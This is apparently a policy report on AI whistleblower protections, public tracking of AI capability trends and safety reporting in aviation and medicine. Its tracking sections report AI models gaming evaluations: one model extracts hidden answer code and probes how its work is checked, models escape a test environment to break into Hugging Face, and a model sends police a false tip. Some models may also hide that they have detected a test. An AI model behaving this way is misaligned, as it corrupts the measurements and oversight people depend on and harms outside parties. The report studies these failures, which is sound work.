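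Contractors fall outside the definition. Early drafts would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as still covering contractors. Its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists their removal among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to find a problem.

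An older law, Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, fills part of the gap. It protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at their company with authority over the matter. Because SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding, this protection now covers any employee who reports that the company has broken its framework. But the section also leaves out contractors, and it does not protect someone who reports a danger that is legal.

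An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 need only show that her report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the developer to keep her in her job while the case continues. The fine for retaliation is a weaker protection, at no more than $10,000 per violation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long court fights over what compensation an employee can claim.

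### The anonymous channel

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the developer must update the person who made a report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

The quarterly report to directors may be the most useful part for catching a gradual danger. If people on four teams each mention a weakened check, a director could see a pattern that none of them could. Some evidence suggests that internal reports help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that American companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This is a correlation, though, and companies that encourage reports may be better run in other ways.

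LawAI notes that a company can probably work out who wrote an anonymous report if only a few people may use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. The Act lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but to win a retaliation case she needs reasonable cause. An honest employee with thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

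### The federal bill and the EU

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a broader proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version, S.1792, on May 15, 2025, and the House version is H.R.3460. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

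The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, including those outside frontier developers. They could report violations of federal law and security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology. They could also report a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to people's health or safety, if the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. They could go to a regulator, the police or any member of Congress. A successful claimant could get her job back with double back pay, and the company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement or compulsory arbitration to stop her.

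The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects even more people, including contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when officials have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The European AI Office had already opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025.

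### Where the hidden threshold lies

None of these laws fits the engineer's case neatly.

| | People protected | What they can report | The engineer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | Weak on danger; better if the changes contradict the published framework |
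| Labor Code Section 1102.5 | All employees | A suspected violation of any law | Unprotected unless the changes add up to a violation |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Uncertain |
| EU rules | Employees, contractors, relatives and others | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | Probably the best argument, if EU law applies to her |

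Under SB 53 she counts as a covered employee because her job is to catch dangerous actions. But she would need reasonable grounds to think that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. She knows that the system misses more than it used to, but not what it will miss. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, and expects the difficulty of estimating such harm to discourage people from reporting.

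She may have a better argument based on the published framework. If the company promised in it that two people would review every flagged action, dropping the weekend reviewer would break that promise, and she could report that. If the company promised only "appropriate human review", she would have to argue that the twelve changes together had made the framework misleading. The company could reply that the statement was true when published and that it had acted in good faith.

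The federal bill sets no minimum number of casualties. Its wording comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have not required a catastrophe under that law, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. But the danger must still be "specific", which is a demanding requirement. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case brought by a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. A danger that depends on speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify, so the engineer may struggle to meet the test without being able to name a victim or a date.

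Her legal position also gets stronger as the danger grows. After four changes, the system is 46 percent more likely to miss a dangerous action than it was at the start, and her managers could easily reverse the changes. A warning would be most useful at this point, when her legal position is weakest. By December she has a stronger case, but the system is three times as likely to miss a dangerous action as it was at the start. If an agent then does serious harm, it will be easy to show that the danger was specific.

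The Directive comes closest to solving this, because it counts acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Without having to predict a disaster, the engineer could argue that twelve lawful steps had together defeated the purpose of that requirement. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, and an engineer working under a California contract probably couldn't use EU law to get her job back.

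### The amendments of July 2026

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, want Congress to pass a stronger version of the federal bill. Much of the published criticism of these laws comes from the same few people. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, helped write the July amendments, LawAI's analysis of SB 53 and two of the opinion pieces. These critics are campaigning for more protection, but anyone can check their reading of the texts.

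Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress:

- delete the words about a failure to "appropriately respond", so that an employee has to show only the danger;
- cover violations of state AI laws, and protect reports to state regulators;
- protect people who help a colleague to report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal;
- protect outside evaluators and anyone else with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement;
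- fine organizations up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation and individuals up to $10,000, with prison for those who deliberately retaliate;
- count equity explicitly in double back pay;
- presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise;
- treat withdrawal of a visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the worker stay in the country while the case continues;
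- ban agreements that discourage reporting, whether or not the company ever enforces them;
- let judges order temporary protection before a case ends;
- protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent.

The first change to the text would help the engineer most. Her managers gave a reason for each of the twelve changes, and under the current text the company could present those reasons as an appropriate response. The second change to the text would let her rely on SB 53 in a federal claim.

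The ban on silencing agreements is meant to help employees who would otherwise never come forward. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The SEC already bans agreements that keep people from reporting securities violations, and in fiscal year 2024 one company paid an $18 million penalty for violating that ban.

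Companies would also take the proposed fines more seriously than California's. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a fine of 1 percent would be $5 million, or 500 times California's maximum. The equity amendment could similarly increase what a company owes. An employee earning $250,000 in salary and $300,000 in equity who lost a year's work would receive $500,000 in double back pay if a court counted only her salary, and $1.1 million if it counted both.

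Public disclosure is the most contentious item, and Gitau and colleagues concede that it has no American precedent. An employee who is wrong about an imminent danger can't take back what she has published. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information, but a description of how to defeat a company's monitoring could be harmful without being classified.

None of the amendments removes "substantial and specific" from the bill, so the engineer would still have to wait for the danger to become clear. Legislators could add a factual test that protects any employee who reports that a developer has materially weakened a safeguard against catastrophic risk, however many steps it took. The engineer could show this by comparing a test result from January with one from December.

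### False alarms and leaks

A lower standard would bring in more mistaken reports. Suppose 200 teams work on AI safeguards and four of them have a serious hidden problem. If people on two of those four teams report it, and people on 5 percent of the other 196 raise a mistaken alarm, officials receive about twelve reports, of which two are right. That number is manageable if officials can tell which two are right, but otherwise they might stop taking the reports seriously after the first few turn out to be wrong.

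Companies also have legitimate secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one of the competitor's employees. Such a law could also protect someone who published details of a dangerous capability that criminals or foreign governments could then copy.

Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The twelve changes are legal, so the engineer would probably be unprotected again if she handed over the system's confidential settings. She could report the dates and the overall miss rates without the settings, but a cautious person would consult a lawyer first.

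AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a tripled miss rate is alarming for that kind of system. A good answer might keep her from raising a false alarm, or convince her that she had something to report.

### Who can judge a report?

Under SB 53, an employee in California can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General but not to Cal OES, which receives the companies' incident reports. LawAI finds this separation unusual. As a result, the Attorney General may never see the company's own reports on the same system unless the two agencies share them, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

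The Attorney General's office can investigate a company that breaks its framework, but it has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger is legal. Cal OES lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An accurate report about lawful drift could therefore reach nobody whose job is to deal with it.

SB 53 lets covered employees use the California Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, though what happens after that is less clear. LawAI's claim that the outside channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality is therefore too pessimistic about the hotline.

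LawAI recommended a designated office for AI reports, preferably one that already handles secure technical information. It suggested the part of the Commerce Department that was then expected to collect reports from AI developers. An office that received both companies' filings and employees' warnings could compare them. If a company stated in its quarterly filing that oversight was unchanged, but an engineer reported that it had weakened twelve times, officials would know what to ask for.

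From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymized yearly figures for the Legislature and the Governor on the reports that covered employees make. A low number will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies are careful or that employees are afraid to report.

Developers could avoid some of this by asking employees regularly instead of waiting for one to come forward. An outside body might survey safety staff anonymously every six months and ask whether the safeguards they work on are stricter or looser than a year ago, and whether managers have overruled any objections. The engineer could then mention the fourth change in April without first deciding that it was dangerous or being called a whistleblower.

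## What does public tracking of AI trends add?

Public tracking of AI trends lets anyone see whether the pace of progress has changed. Researchers measure successive models on a common scale and publish the results, ideally on a schedule. Readers can then compare results over time, which is also the main benefit of asking safety staff the same survey questions every six months.

Tracking AI trends can show whether a new record also means faster progress than expected, which a test of one model can't show. In early 2026 the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so a model released two and a half months later should have reached between six and seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities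 again*, a forecaster who had predicted about 24 hours for the end of the year doesn't take the exact twelve-hour figure literally, but accepts that the prediction was too low.

### Five trackers and what they can see

The International AI Safety Report has the broadest scope. The countries at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, asked for it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They synthesize existing research and, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, make no specific policy recommendations. Shorter updates appear between the yearly reports, such as the *Second Key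 Update* (2025) on technical safeguards and risk management.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and the UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

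The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests of AI models. It had evaluated more than 30 by the end of 2025, but until then it had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The first public report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. It covers hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

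The other two trackers, METR and the research group Epoch AI, are private nonprofits.

| | Set up by | How often it reports | Access to unreleased models | Latest findings on trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Countries at the Bletchley summit | Yearly, with shorter updates | Relies mainly on published evidence | Second full report, February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | First full report due in 2027 | Relies mainly on published evidence | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
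| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Trends report in December 2025, separate posts since | Tests some, by agreement with developers | Update on hacking, May 2026 |
| METR | Private nonprofit | Irregularly | Tests some, on terms agreed with developers | Capability update, November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Private nonprofit | As new models appear | Mostly uses released models | Index scores that include GPT-6 Astra |

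None of the five can compel a company to hand over a model or data, so a series can have gaps that readers don't notice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 2026 update, the page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases.

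Yearly reports also go out of date quickly. According to the February 2026 report, agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2026, in *AI Safety*). If that length doubles every four months, it will be about four hours when the next yearly report appears.

### Hacking speeds up

The UK institute measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, and later models exceeded both trends.

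The institute could see the change because it had kept measuring the same kind of task and had put its earlier estimate on record. Instead of treating each new model as one more impressive result, officials could compare it with that estimate and learn within three months that their expectations for the next year were wrong by a factor of two.

One or two strong models can shorten an estimated doubling time by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when the next models beat even the faster trend, although a single large jump could produce the same pattern. The AI Security Institute calls its set of hacking tasks narrow, but a different kind of test gives the results some support. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

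The institute published its update about two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The update gave fair warning that models were improving at hacking faster than expected. But the attack also required a test environment that the models could escape, and no public series tracks how well companies confine their models.

### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each task, mostly by paying people to try. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

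P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though readers often mistake it for how long the model can work by itself.

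To find h, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. When a model can complete most of the long tasks too, the position of the curve depends on a few results, some of them for tasks whose human times are estimates.

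*How to game the METR plot* made a similar objection to the earlier set, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the newest models. One or two more successes there would raise a model's horizon significantly. Many of those tasks were hacking contests and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models to solve for commercial reasons. A model could therefore improve faster on METR's chart than at other tasks.

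METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the new set, released only in January, was already nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding harder tasks solves this problem but can change the measured trend. When METR moved to the new set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. Someone who saw only the headline figures might have concluded that AI progress had sped up in January. A change like this could also set off a false alarm on a CUSUM chart.

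METR dealt with this by measuring old models again and publishing both sets of figures. However, it could remeasure only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to testers.

### One model, three estimates

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would check its work. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

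| How METR counts the cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks determine where the curve falls. If the model cheats on a 20-hour task, nobody learns whether it could have done the work without cheating. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative tasks.

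METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That may well have been right, but if researchers use the old trend to interpret a doubtful measurement, they can't use that measurement to detect a break in the trend.

The rate of cheating turned out to be more useful than the time horizon. Two weeks after METR published its evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face while trying to get around a test. The rate is imperfect because the wording of a task can affect it. But it should stay low however capable models become, so a steady increase would be a bad sign whatever one's view of AI progress.

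### How an index delays saturation

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it doesn't stop working when models master one of them. Not every model has taken every test, and the index fills the gaps by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. Its basic equation is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A new, harder test can go on the same scale once some models have taken both it and an older test.

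The equation also shows how saturation can hide improvement. If α is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and one more point of ability raises that to 73 percent. A model three points above the difficulty scores 95 percent, and one more point raises that only to 98 percent. The gain in ability is the same, but on the easier test a few badly written questions could hide it.

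Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's overall index with 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. On the separate indices, Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone worried about hacking would care more about software engineering than mathematics, and the overall score hides the difference, so it is good that Epoch publishes both kinds of index.

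### Models the public hasn't seen

METR adds a model to its time-horizon page only after the developer has released it, and the tests usually take at least a week or two. Meanwhile, the developer may be using a better model.

Four METR researchers worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, with access to results from unreleased models. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had estimated 1.7 times in its report on a recent model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased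 models.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error, but including the unreleased models also changed the shape of the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that finds the acceleration alarming, concedes that the public models alone fit a less alarming explanation, in which progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

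A jump and a change of pace look alike at first. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. After four months, a single jump of five points and a doubling of the pace would both put it five points above the old trend. After a year, the gap would still be five points with the jump but 15 with the faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fitted well. Early results from unreleased models help people find out sooner which is happening.

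The public had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which of its findings depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies still decide whether to grant such access. Even so, the 11-week study went much deeper than an ordinary pre-release test. In its test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access and used five tasks, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

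### More capable, or more dangerous?

All these measures concern what models can do under test conditions. The tasks in METR's original set have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas real work is often vague and depends on knowing the people and the project.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark-based charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in that work than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in real use with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

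This is good evidence against treating a time horizon as a forecast of when research will be automated. It is less reassuring about accidents. One of Anthropic's cheaper models sent Philadelphia's police a false murder tip using only a web form. None of the five trackers regularly measures how many agents companies run or what those agents can access.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists this among the report's critical findings because it makes tests less reliable. Apollo Research, another group that evaluates models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The new model may have detected tests less often, or it may have detected them just as often without mentioning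 it.

The rate of bad behavior on a chart could therefore fall because models have become better at hiding it. METR took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol cheating openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection. Outside testers can't tell whether behavior has really improved without comparing test results with records of what the model does in ordinary use inside the company.

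### When experts disagree

Two weeks after the METR study, OpenAI published data on its own research. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. One company seems to be moving at twice its old pace, and the other at nearly the same pace as before. A panel that had to agree on one sentence might leave out this difference and write that AI is speeding up AI research by an uncertain amount. An official would want to know why the results differ, since the companies may really be progressing at different rates or may just measure progress differently.

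International panels risk this kind of blandness because they must be acceptable to many governments. The UN panel's mandate offers some protection. It calls for documenting disagreements as well as consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026). A panel can do this by publishing the range of its members' estimates and the reasons for the highest and lowest.

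Agreement between sources can also mislead. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so a minister who finds that the chart and the report agree may have seen the same measurement twice.

### Better measures

Trackers can answer many of these objections by using several indicators that fail for different reasons. If time horizons, hacking simulations and companies' records of real work all show progress speeding up, saturation or a badly chosen set of tasks is an unlikely explanation. If the indicators diverge, as Naam's data and METR's chart do, people at least know not to rely on any one of them alone.

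Harder tasks give the best models room to raise their scores again. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores only 12 percent on a new set of tasks covering hacking, biology, automated AI research and other fields. METR updated its measurements on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

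METR's update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks that no model can yet do are useful in a series because the first successes will be easy to notice. But people have to grade such work, which is slower than an automatic check and leaves more room for dispute.

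Some measures change before the capabilities of publicly released models do, including results from unreleased models, the computing power a company has committed to its next training run, and companies' own figures on automated research. Most of this information is private, so trackers will depend on voluntary access until a law requires developers to supply it.

### What would a report need to prompt a decision?

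Most trend reports describe how AI is changing and leave readers to work out what it means for them. A report that an official could act on would need to contain:

- results on a stable set of tasks, with old models measured again whenever the tasks change;
- at least one measure from unreleased models, and a description of anything the company withheld;
- the previous forecast, what happened instead, and how large a difference the researchers would treat as a real change of pace;
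- figures on how widely companies use the models, what access they have, and how often safeguards fail;
- the main explanations for the result, including the ones its writers find less likely;
- an estimate of how much time is left to prepare, compared with how long the preparation takes.

The last item is the rarest, and the UK institute's two estimates of the doubling time show why it matters. As a hypothetical example, suppose that models can now complete eight-hour hacking tasks, that a country's defenses would fail against models that can complete 64-hour tasks, and that improving those defenses takes 18 months. Models would reach the dangerous level after three doublings. If each doubling takes eight months, the government has 24 months and can wait six months before it starts improving its defenses. If each takes 4.7 months, the government has about 14 months and should have started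 about four months ago.

The government can use this calculation without knowing the exact level at which models become dangerous. If the defenses would actually hold until models could complete 128-hour tasks, twice the assumed level, the government would gain only 4.7 months on the faster trend and would still have to start within a month. When growth is this fast, an error in the pace can matter more than an error in the dangerous level, and the pace is what trackers are best placed to measure. But only the people who would have to do the work can supply the 18-month estimate.

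## How have standing reporting systems done in other fields?

California has collected incident reports from AI developers for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether such reports can reveal a slowly growing danger. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had routine safety reporting for decades. In each field, it has revealed hazards that looked minor in individual cases, but has also failed badly.

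### Aviation: a waiver for honest mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

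The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then paid for a national reporting system and asked NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter. They then remove every identifying detail and destroy the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts can't hold jobs at the FAA or an airline while they work for ASRS.

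Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it waives the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

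The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still penalize a pilot who broke a rule deliberately, but it has to prove the case with other evidence. This is close to the narrow safe harbor that would suit AI companies.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023 and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. Its analysts, who can't order anyone to fix a problem, have issued about 8,150 safety alerts from 2.3 million reports in fifty years, or about one for every 280 reports.

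The system's best-known success began with Captain William Monan's 1979 study of distraction in hazardous airline incidents. NASA's *ASRS Directline* credits the study with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from nonessential conversation and tasks during takeoff, landing and other critical parts of a flight. The collected reports showed that the problem was widespread, whereas one distracted crew would hardly have justified a national rule.

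### Why the counts are not accident rates

The number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39 percent. The number of flights also fell sharply during the pandemic, so the drop doesn't mean that flying became safer. Dividing reports by flights would give the rate of reporting, not the rate of incidents. The FAA warns that many people never report, that those who do may misjudge what they saw, and that nobody verifies most reports. It advises against using the reports to measure trends.

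In a later review of 63 reports involving the sterile cockpit rule, 48 percent described an aircraft straying from its assigned altitude, according to NASA's *The Sterile Cockpit*. Such reports show what can go wrong when crews break the rule, but they can't show how often crews break it. Researchers would have to question a random sample of crews to find out. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) says more generally that valid conclusions about a whole population require this kind of sampling.

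### Close calls over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate aviation. Its chairwoman told Congress how much evidence had existed before the collision (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The figures below cover different periods between 2018 and early 2025.

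| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Pilots' reports to one safety program | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 18 |
| Radar data | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 67 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend | 180 |
| FAA risk-detection system | Helicopters and airplanes within about a mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 4,680 |

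The pilots' reports revealed the hazard but little about its scale. The FAA had the radar data but didn't use it to track close approaches until after the collision. Its risk-detection system flagged 874 events near the airport in about three years, but reviewers, who were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none as near collisions.

Air traffic controllers had also seen the problem. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations as part of the collision's probable cause.

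ASRS helped produce a rule within about two years because the regulator acted on a study of the reports. At Reagan National, the regulator had far more data and a specific proposal from its own staff but did not act.

### Drug safety: looking for an odd proportion

Before a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer usually tests it on a few thousand people, too few to reveal a rare side effect. Regulators therefore collect spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send when they suspect a drug has caused harm. These reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so regulators can't calculate a rate of side effects from them alone.

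They can partly get around this by comparing reports with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis described one such measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), in 2001. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator holds these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2 percent of the reports on the new drug, but only 0.5 percent of the reports on other drugs:

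PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 4

Evans and colleagues flagged a drug and reaction for a closer look if the pair had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared tests whether chance could easily explain the difference. They applied these criteria to 15 new drugs in Britain and found 481 signals. About 70 percent were known side effects, 13 percent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17 percent needed further investigation.

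A PRR of 4 doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. If patients sent in another 1,000 reports of nausea from the new drug, liver failure would fall to 1 percent of the drug's reports and the PRR would drop to 2, though the drug would be just as dangerous to the liver.

Most side effects also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 percent never reached the authorities, with the middle half of the estimates between 82 and 98 percent. Across that range, one report could stand for anywhere from between five and six cases to 50, so nobody can find the true number simply by scaling up the reports. A 2023 review by García-Abeijon and colleagues found that health workers often failed to report because they thought only serious reactions mattered, or because reporting took time and effort.

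### A vaccine and a painkiller

Spontaneous reports work best when the harm is rare and unusual. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea, was introduced in the United States in late 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into another. The reports were few compared with the roughly 1.5 million doses given, but officials took them seriously because the condition is uncommon and usually followed soon after the dose. They recommended suspending use of the vaccine while they investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

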